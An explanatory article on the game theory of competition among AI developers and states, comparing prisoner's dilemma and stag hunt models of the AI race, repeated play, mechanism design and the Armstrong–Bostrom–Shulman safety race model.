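# Game theory of coordination among AI developers and AI agents, and its use in AI governance

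## The ideas from game theory that the models use

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Strategists have long applied it to arms races and nuclear deterrence, and economists to patent races and price wars. Researchers now increasingly apply it to the development of powerful AI. Several companies, and behind them the United States and China, are building such systems at the same time, and how careful each can be depends partly on how fast the others go. Game theory also applies to a newer situation, in which AI systems acting for people or firms deal with one another.

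Most models of AI development are meant to explain why developers who say they would like to slow down together don't do it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, also wanted more time, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slow down.

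The two remarks came from different sessions. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reprints the journalist Robert Wright's account of the interview, Hassabis added that a pause by one company or nation is "no use unless the whole world agrees". Amodei spoke in a joint session with Hassabis, and the World Economic Forum's transcript shows that the rivals he had in mind were states. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work that out. Fudenberg and Koh, like Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* before them, also credit Amodei with saying that a slower pace "would be better for the world", but the Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute the remark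 to Hassabis. The puzzle remains after this correction, because Amodei told Hassabis in the same session that he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines.

### Two games that look alike

A game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff for each player in every outcome. The players here are developers, meaning companies or states that build frontier AI. A strategy is a complete plan of action. A payoff is a number for how much a player likes an outcome, counting everything the player cares about, including profit, the risk of disaster and any concern for other people. Choosing whom to treat as the players is already a judgement, as Amodei's remark shows, because a game between two companies and a game between two governments may have quite different payoffs.

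Suppose developers A and B each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and slowing down. Slowing down can mean pausing (stopping development) or pacing (advancing only as fast as safety work allows). In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is the strategy that gives A the highest payoff, given what B does. If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. B has the same payoffs, so B also races.

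A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. If both players slow down, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. If only one races, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by racing too. If both race, a player that slows down drops from 1 to 0, so this is the only equilibrium. Yet both players would be better off if both slowed down, since each would get 3 instead of 1. That change would be a Pareto improvement, which makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, but neither player can bring it about alone.

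This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a later story about two suspects, each of whom does better by confessing, whatever the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that only the order of the four payoffs matters for the argument and that each player needs to know only its own payoffs, so a developer in this position does not have to guess what its rival is thinking.

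In another version of the game, the only change is that the payoff for racing past a rival that slows down falls from 5 to 2, perhaps because the lone racer is also exposed to the danger it creates.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A now gets 3 by slowing down and only 2 by racing. If B races, A still gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Neither strategy is dominant, because each player does best by doing what the other does. Both slowing down and both racing are equilibria, since a player that switches alone drops from 3 to 2 in the first case and from 1 to 0 in the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone.

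A's best choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to slow down. If that chance is p, slowing down gives A 3p on average, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing down is better when p is above one half. (A third equilibrium lies exactly at one half, where each player picks at random with even odds.) The definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather sit together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

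The newsletter Transformer described the executives at Davos as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that each would prefer to slow down but none would do so alone. That is true in both tables. The tables differ in how a developer would act if it were certain that its rivals had slowed down, and Hassabis's answer does not show which applies. He was asked whether he would advocate a general pause. A player in the first table would also advocate one, because 3 is better than 1, but would then be tempted to cheat. Wright also points out that the answer was easy to give, since nobody expects all the other companies to agree. Both situations occur in Fudenberg and Koh's own model. A firm develops regardless of its rival while the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, and once the risk is high enough, it stops if and only if its rival stops.

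### Repeated play and patience

Developers release model after model, so a developer that cheats this year will face the same rivals next year. To compare payoffs at different dates, economists discount future payoffs by multiplying a payoff one round away by a factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff two rounds away by δ², and so on. A patient player has a δ near 1. Receiving 3 in every round forever, starting now, is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 if δ is 0.9.

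Let A and B play the first table again and again, each using a strategy called the grim trigger: slow down until someone races, then race for good. A player that keeps to it earns 3/(1 − δ). A player that breaks it earns 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to it is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least ½. At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 15 and cheating 9. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so cooperation can't be sustained. In general, δ must be at least the gain from cheating once (here 5 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and being punished (here 5 − 1). The result therefore depends on the size of the payoffs, whereas in a single round only their order matters.

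According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash made most of these points in comments on Flood and Dresher's work, including that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game will end. This matters for AI because one developer might win outright and end the game. If the players value a payoff next year at 0.95 of the same payoff now, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the contest will still be open then, the effective δ is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and cooperation can just hold. If the chance is 50 per cent, δ falls to 0.475 and cooperation fails, even though the players are just as patient.

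A risk of disaster reduces the value of future payoffs, just as discounting does. Fudenberg and Koh work in continuous time and add the disaster rate to the discount rate r. A steady income of 1 a year is worth 20 at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, but only 10 if there is also a disaster risk of 5 per cent a year. A risk that is present whatever the players do weakens the grim trigger, because it shrinks the future in which punishment would take place. But a risk that is present only while somebody is racing helps cooperation, because a player that cheats shortens its own expected future.

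The calculation also assumes that players see a defection before the next round and that no one knows which round is the last. If the players know the last round, both race in it because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in the round before can then change the last one, so they race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* sets out this argument, then cites work by Kreps, by Andreoni and Miller, and by others which found that people cooperate more than the argument implies when they are unsure how cooperative the other player is. Flood and Dresher's first pair of subjects, who played a hundred rounds, also did not defect throughout. Even when δ is high, racing in every round remains an equilibrium, so patience makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

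### Empty threats

Some Nash equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. In a game between a leading developer and a follower, the follower moves first. If it slows down, the leader gets 4 and the follower 2. If it races, the leader can keep its safety tests, which gives the leader 2 and the follower 3, or drop them, which makes disaster likely and gives both −5.

The leader announces that it will drop its tests if the follower races. A follower that believes this slows down, because slowing down gives it 2 and racing would give it −5. The leader then gets 4 without having to carry out its threat. Neither player gains by changing only its own plan, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But if the follower races anyway, the leader gets 2 by keeping its tests and −5 by dropping them, so it keeps them. The follower can foresee this, so it races and gets 3.

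The method used here is backward induction, which finds the best choice at the last move and then works back towards the first (Turocy and von Stengel, *Game Theory*, 2003). A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players would still want to carry out their threats and promises when the time came. The grim trigger meets this condition when δ is at least ½. After a defection, each player expects the other to race forever, so racing yields 1 and slowing down yields 0. The threat still has a weakness, because both players would gain by forgiving the defection and going back to 3 each. If they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters defection. Subgame perfection does not exclude this, because it considers changes by only one player at a time.

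The leader could make its threat credible with a commitment device, meaning anything that makes backing down later impossible or unprofitable. Making such a threat credible may not be desirable.

### Safety as a public good

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person whose action causes it. Safety investment is the effort, computing power or time that a developer spends on lowering the chance of disaster, and it has a large externality. Suppose a precaution costs its developer 4 and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost each of two developers 300. The precaution saves each of them 3 on average. A developer deciding alone would have to spend 4 to save 3, so it declines. If both took the precaution, each would save 6 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 2. If only one does, it loses 1 while its rival gains 3. These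 four payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1) have the same order as those in the first table, so the externality produces a prisoner's dilemma.

A large enough loss can give a developer a self-interested reason to take the precaution. If the loss were 500 instead of 300, the precaution would save its own developer 5, more than the 4 it costs. Roussel and colleagues base their argument about states on this possibility. They argue that loss of control over a superintelligent system would be a "public cost", borne by both the developer and its rival, and that it might be large enough to outweigh the prize. People outside the industry would bear it too, but neither developer counts their losses, so even two developers that cooperated perfectly could spend too little on safety.

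Protection from a shared disaster is a public good, because no one can exclude others from it and one person's protection doesn't reduce anyone else's. Plenty of other safety work benefits a particular buyer. For example, a bank will pay for a filter that stops its chatbot from insulting customers.

Experimenters study such goods with the public goods game. Ten players hold 10 units each and may put them into a common pot, which the experimenter triples and divides evenly. Each unit in the pot returns 3 to the group but only 0.3 to the player who gave it, so keeping it is the dominant strategy. Each player ends with 30 units if everyone gives everything and 10 if no one gives, but a player who keeps all 10 while the other nine give theirs ends with 37. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because contributions to safety need not add up as units in a pot do. In Fudenberg and Koh's main model,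 only the most advanced technology determines the risk, so one firm's stopping does not end the danger if its rival continues. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the rival stops too, as in the stag hunt.

### Choosing the rules

The ideas so far concern how players behave under fixed rules. Mechanism design is the study of which rules would lead self-interested players to produce an outcome somebody wants. Such rules have to meet two requirements.

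An agreement works only if each player wants to join it. Suppose that racing to develop AI is worth 6 to the leader and 1 to the laggard, and that a joint slowdown would be worth 5 to the leader and 4 to the laggard. The slowdown would raise the total from 7 to 9, but the leader would refuse because it would be worse off. If the laggard pays the leader 2 to slow down, the leader ends with 7 and the laggard with 2, so both do better than by racing. This requirement matters most for treaties, since a state can decline to sign. A company cannot refuse a national law so easily, though it may be able to move or to lobby.

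Players must also gain nothing by lying. Suppose a regulator wants one of two developers to run an expensive test that benefits both. It would like the developer with the lower cost to do it, but only the developers know their costs, which are 4 and 7. If the regulator pays whatever cost a developer states, both will exaggerate. The regulator can instead give the job to the lower bidder and pay it the amount of the higher bid. If both bid honestly, the first developer runs the test and receives 7. It would still receive 7 if it bid 6, but if it bid 8 it would lose the job and a profit of 3. The second developer could win only by bidding below 4, and would then receive 4 for work that costs it 7. Neither can gain by lying, because a developer's bid affects whether it wins but not how much it is paid if it wins.

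To get honest bids, the regulator pays 7 for work that costs 4. The scheme fails if the bidders collude, since the second developer could agree to bid 20 and split the extra payment with the first.

### Developers and AI agents as players

An AI agent is a deployed AI system that chooses actions itself and may deal with other agents. Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, gave the example of OpenClaw on the Forum's podcast. OpenClaw is a personal assistant that can act on a user's email and calendar, and its code is open, so anyone can alter it. The definitions above apply to an agent as they do to a company, with payoffs representing whatever goals its choices in fact serve. But agents can be copied, read and reprogrammed in ways that developers cannot.

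If two copies of one program play the game in the first table, receive the same input and use no randomness, they make the same choice. The outcomes in which one gets 5 and the other gets 0 then cannot occur, leaving only 3 each or 1 each. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives each copy a reason to cooperate, since neither choice causes the other. Agents in use usually see different inputs and involve some randomness, so this reasoning applies less clearly to them. Copying also weakens punishment, because an owner whose agent has a bad reputation can start a new copy under a different name, and the grim trigger works only on a player that others can recognise.

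A player that could inspect its opponent's program might learn what the opponent will do before choosing its own move, and could even make its cooperation depend on what it finds. This is hard with present systems because a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read like a contract. An owner can also reprogram an agent between rounds, turning a cooperative one into an aggressive one, so a long record of good conduct is weaker evidence of future conduct than it would be for a firm. But a regulator facing badly behaved agents can require their owners to change the agents themselves, whereas with companies and states it can usually change only the rules.

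## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the payoff for racing past a rival that slows down. That payoff depends on how likely a racing developer is to cause a disaster and how bad the disaster would be.

### The threshold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong from August 2026, works out this payoff for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every kind of thinking. Each of two sides either builds it or pauses. If both pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. A side that builds alone loses control of its system with probability q, and then everyone gets D, a large negative number. Otherwise it wins and gets W. On average it gets

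(1 − q)W + qD.

A side whose rival pauses does better to pause too when this is below 0, that is, when

q > W / (W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. If disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/10, or 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

The post assumes that losing to a rival who keeps control is as bad as winning is good, and that if both sides build, each is equally likely to finish first. With W = 10 and D = −90, one side's payoffs are:

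| Outcome | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, the rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| It pauses, the rival builds | −14 | −26 |

At 5 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by building whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer the 0 they get if both pause to the −4.5 they get if both build. At 20 per cent, it is a stag hunt, because each side does better by matching the other. If the other pauses, pausing yields 0 and building yields −10. If the other builds, building yields −18 and pausing yields −26.

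The last comparison depends on the post's assumption that the first superintelligence decides the outcome, so a second builder adds no danger. The post's author points out in a comment that if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, pausing can become the best choice whatever the rival does. With the numbers above, if two systems each have an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control, the total risk is 36 per cent. Both sides building is then worth −32.4, worse than the −26 from pausing alone, and neither side would need an agreement to hold back.

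### Enforcement or assurance

At q = 5 per cent, an agreement to pause fails even if each side trusts the other completely, because each would gain 5 by breaking it. The agreement would need a penalty of more than 5 for a side that builds alone. At 20 per cent no penalty is necessary, but each side needs assurance that the other is pausing.

The table also shows how much assurance a side needs that its rival will pause. If the rival pauses, a side does 10 worse by building than by pausing. If the rival builds, it does 8 worse by pausing than by building. Pausing is therefore better when the chance p that the rival will pause satisfies 10p > 8(1 − p), or p above 44 per cent. In general, p must be above (1 − q)W / (q|D|). The required confidence is 90 per cent at q = 11 per cent, barely over the threshold, but only 11 per cent at q = 50 per cent. Two sides with perfect trust could agree to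 pause at the threshold, but real governments would need the risk to be a good deal higher.

Fear of losing does not change the threshold, because a side that builds alone cannot lose the race. The post makes this point against people who argue that defeat would be unbearable. But the fear does raise the confidence a side needs, which would go from 44 to 62 per cent if losing were three times as bad as winning is good.

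In practice the two remedies overlap. Even in the stag hunt, a penalty of 5 for building alone would lower the required confidence from 44 to 35 per cent, and nobody can punish a breach without first detecting it. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt matters most when penalties cannot be imposed, as is often the case between great powers. An agreement without penalties may hold in a stag hunt if each side can see what the other is doing, but it would not hold in a prisoner's dilemma.

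In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of those who want the United States to race and conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states care above all about survival. If so, they argue, racing threatens a state's survival in three ways. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack first. A system able to defeat a superpower could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions. Each state would therefore rather hold back if it believed the other would.

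In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a state gets 2 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. (The printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will, which is why they say that verification could be far from perfect. The necessary confidence depends on how much a state loses by racing when its rival doesn't, and they assume that this loss is large. They say that the necessary confidence falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection widens, but this isn't quite right. If the payoff for defecting alone were 9 instead of 2, the gap would be the same but the necessary confidence would be 50 per cent.

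They also describe a case in which racing is rational. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It goes ahead because that is the smaller risk. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent.

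### What a side gives up by pausing

In the LessWrong model, if both sides pause, neither gets the prize. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead assumes that one of two countries is certain to build AGI, meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in most work. The countries choose only whether to hurry. The first to succeed gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either hurries, both lose c. A country that does not hurry has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that does.

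A country that hurries alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Its average payoff changes by (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the first term is 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 12 and a stag hunt if c is above 12. The report's title describes only one of these two cases. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

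Roussel and colleagues let one state be ahead of the other. Four numbers describe their contest:

- the capability gap, which is how far the frontrunner leads;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, in units of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, which Roussel and colleagues describe as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, although in their formulas it sets how strongly a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins.

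In the model, each state either pauses, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or races, which carries a 15 per cent risk if that state wins. The 15 per cent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38 to 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. Those surveys concerned advanced AI in general, but the model attributes all of the risk to racing and none to careful development, which makes pausing look better than the surveys alone would justify.

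Suppose the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1. If two states are equal, one that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If the gap between them is 0.2, the frontrunner wins 88 per cent of the time when both race or both pause, and the laggard can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. The formulas in the paper's appendix give four situations, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be.

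| Situation | Equal states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Only the laggard races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Each pauses only if the other does | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two boundaries for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A lead removes the problem of trust, because a frontrunner that fears catastrophe enough will pause whatever the laggard does. This gives some support to people who want their own country to get well ahead and then slow down. But when the harm from a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 3.6, equal states could pause together if they trusted each other, whereas a laggard would race regardless.

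If the risk of disaster is 15 per cent, the LessWrong formula makes a mutual pause possible only when disaster is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the threshold for equal states is only 1.6. Most of the difference comes from how they define a pause. In their model a state that pauses can still win, so two equal states that both pause each have a 50 per cent chance of winning safely. Such a pause is closer to pacing development than to stopping it. States would give up much more under a long prohibition, so the higher figure is the better guide to whether they would accept one.

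Two of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute's October 2025 statement calls for the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. The affiliation is a reason to look closely at the choice of 15 per cent and the meaning of "pause", though it does not affect the algebra, which anyone can check. *The Selfish Moratorium* (Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven), the research group's essay for general readers, acknowledges the result's limits, saying that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more from racing than they risk.

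### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable. Each state would be tempted to break the agreement and suddenly race ahead, because a state that fell a few months behind might never catch up. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, said a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It added that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

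The LessWrong post responds to Hunter Ash, who compares AI with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can fire back if attacked. Ash says that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that didn't build one would have nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

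The threshold formula gives 50 per cent only when disaster is no worse than winning is good. Ash's number is therefore too high for anyone who thinks human extinction would be much worse than that. His point about retaliation is harder to answer, because a grim trigger cannot deter a defection that ends the game. Aschenbrenner, too, mentions both the incentive to race and the fear that others will act on it, and that fear is enough to cause a race even in a stag hunt. If one side could finish before the other noticed, a government might reasonably think there is less than a 44 per cent chance that its rival is pausing, in which case its best choice is to build.

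There can be a case for racing even if the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma, but that case depends on what rivals can hide from each other. It also has to account for how a rival would react if it saw the other side close to success. In the August 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord said that plans to win the race often ignore this reaction, and that China would have a strong incentive to strike before it lost its nuclear deterrent.

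Alibaba's announcement is weaker evidence than it looks. In both games a player races when it expects its rivals to race, so a company that races when there is no agreement could be playing either one. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues more generally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people may be going as fast as they can in a situation that does not reward speed. Grace imagines cities hurrying to drag giant wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, although nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

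Rivals also have choices besides racing and pausing together. Ord's unpublished note *AI races* argues that companies are unlikely to settle on very low levels of safety because all of them have better options, such as drawing lots for who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research. With the payoffs above, a race with a 20 per cent risk gives each side −18. Suppose instead that the two sides draw lots for who builds, and the winner can then work slowly enough to cut the risk to 5 per cent. Each side expects −4.5 before the draw. The loser expects −14 after it, which is still better than the −18 from restarting the race. But if a race carried a risk of only 10 per cent, restarting it would be worth −9, and the loser would break the agreement.

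### Whose estimate of the risk, and whose prize

These calculations use the same q for both sides, but each side acts on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose A puts the risk at 20 per cent and B at 5 per cent, with the same W and D as before. A would pause if B did. B expects to gain 5 by building alone, so it builds, and A then builds as well. Better inspection would not help, because B does not want to pause and A already knows this. Getting both to pause would require changing B's estimate, paying B to pause or penalising it for building. Abraham and colleagues accordingly treat both a shared assessment of the risk and a means of verification as conditions for cooperation between the United States and China.

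Each developer may also think itself more careful than the other. Grace, writing in TIME in 2023, compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking slowly, but one person thinks that Bob might run, and that it would be safer to run too, but more carefully than Bob. If each developer puts the risk from its own system at 5 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 20 per cent, both will build, even though each thinks the other's project is reckless.

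Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that AI is not a coordination problem at all, because too many of the people building it don't want to slow down and don't believe in the risks. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out. Karnofsky volunteered that he is married to Anthropic's president and is not a neutral party, and his argument defends his employer's decision to compete. His remark about dropping out is also weak evidence against a coordination problem, since in a stag hunt with five companies, the other four would also carry on if only one stopped. Disbelief in the risks is a more serious objection, because companies that don't believe in them would be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in a game where they prefer racing. Hassabis's answer at Davos six months later suggests that this objection does not apply to all of the companies.

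The LessWrong post replies that the people in charge do take the risk seriously, citing estimates of at least 10 per cent from Amodei and Elon Musk. Whether 10 per cent is enough depends on how heavily those people weigh disaster against winning. If disaster matters 9 times as much to them as winning, 10 per cent is exactly the threshold, and a side would need to be certain that its rival would also hold back. If disaster matters 99 times as much, a side would need only 9 per cent confidence. No one has measured this ratio for any leader, and it could be far lower for a leader than for the public. Karnofsky suspects that some people would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. Such a person values winning at least as much as avoiding disaster, which puts the threshold at 50 per cent or higher.

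Decision-makers may also have private motives other than money. A commenter on the LessWrong post observed that fast progress could determine whether an ageing decision-maker dies of old age or lives indefinitely. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power as a danger to the state, but the few people who would hold that power might see it as a benefit. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational player, but they acknowledge that politicians facing an election may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interest. A nation's leaders may therefore not choose a pause even if it is in the nation's interest.

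### Talk of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. The stag hunt shows how the description could do harm by itself. In the case with a 20 per cent risk, a government that sees a 60 per cent chance of its rival pausing does better to pause, with an average payoff of −10.4 against −13.2 for building. If speeches and advertisements persuade it that the chance is only 30 per cent, the average payoff is −18.2 for pausing and −15.6 for building, so it builds. Its rival sees this and builds too, so the description of a race comes true. In a prisoner's dilemma the same speeches would change nothing, because both sides would race anyway.

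Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) argues that this is happening between the United States and China, drawing on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. It reports that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government also has not moved to gather computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would require.

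This is good evidence against the claim that Beijing is already running such a project, but weaker evidence about the future. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and the five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions exploring paths towards it. A government could also change course before its published plans reflect the change. American talk of a race makes such a change more likely, and has already weakened the position of people in China who want restraint. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that Washington's new AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

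## How competition sets the level of safety

Developers partly choose the risk of disaster, which is fixed in a payoff table for racing and pausing. They do so by dividing their money, computing power and time between safety and getting ahead. How much they put into safety depends on what their rivals do, how badly each developer wants to win and, in most models, how many developers there are.

### A race in which safety costs points

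*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between n developers to build the first powerful AI. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Each developer has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The developer with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

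A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much worse a developer finds a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 the developer does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. A developer gains 1 point by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 1.5, two developers can differ in ability by at most 1.5 points, so dropping precautions can make up for most differences. If μ is 10, they can differ by up to 10 points, and 1 point is rarely enough to close the gap.

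Suppose no developer knows any developer's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all n developers choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one developer considers lowering its s by a small amount ε.

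Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of rivals. (A larger field contains more rivals to overtake, but each is less likely to be the one in front.) An additional win replaces a rival's win. The developer expects s if it wins and s(1 − e) if a rival does, so the switch is worth se. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to be safe, which costs ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

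se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

and s is 1 whenever the formula gives more than 1.

With two developers, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each developer's safety level s is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 per cent. If one developer cuts s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.67 percentage points, which adds 0.005 to its expected payoff. The added risk of disaster if it wins subtracts 0.01 × ½, also 0.005. If three more developers join, the gain from the same cut is still 0.005, but the loss falls to 0.002 because each developer now wins only one time in five. All five therefore keep cutting until s reaches 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

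This competition leaves the developers themselves worse off. If two developers both kept s at 1, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.375 in equilibrium. But either could then gain by lowering its own s slightly, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each developer knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak developers gamble and strong ones can afford more care. As long as μ is below en − e + 1, the chance of disaster is

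1 − μn / [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

With two developers and the same e and μ as before, each developer's safety s is half its capability x. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and disaster is 50 per cent likely. With five developers, the winner's average capability rises to 1.25, but s is only a fifth of x, so the winner's safety averages 0.25 and disaster is 75 per cent likely.

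If everyone's capability is public, the ablest developer always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. Let the leader's safety be s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays back as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that, or 1 if its lead is large enough. When μ is at least e, the chance of disaster is

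1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

With two developers, the average lead is 0.5. Safety cannot exceed 1 even when the lead does, so average safety is slightly lower than 0.5 and disaster is about 52 per cent likely. With five developers, the average lead is only 0.25, which makes disaster about 75 per cent likely. The last two columns below use the same formulas with an enmity of 0.5 and μ still at 1.5.

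| What developers know | Two, e = 1 | Five, e = 1 | Two, e = 0.5 | Five, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

In this model, developers are most careful when none of them knows how capable any developer is, including itself, though this finding does not hold under every change of assumptions. Lower enmity improves safety in every row of the table. When developers have no information about capability, only the product of enmity and the number of developers matters, so four developers with an enmity of 0.5 are exactly as careful as two with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects.

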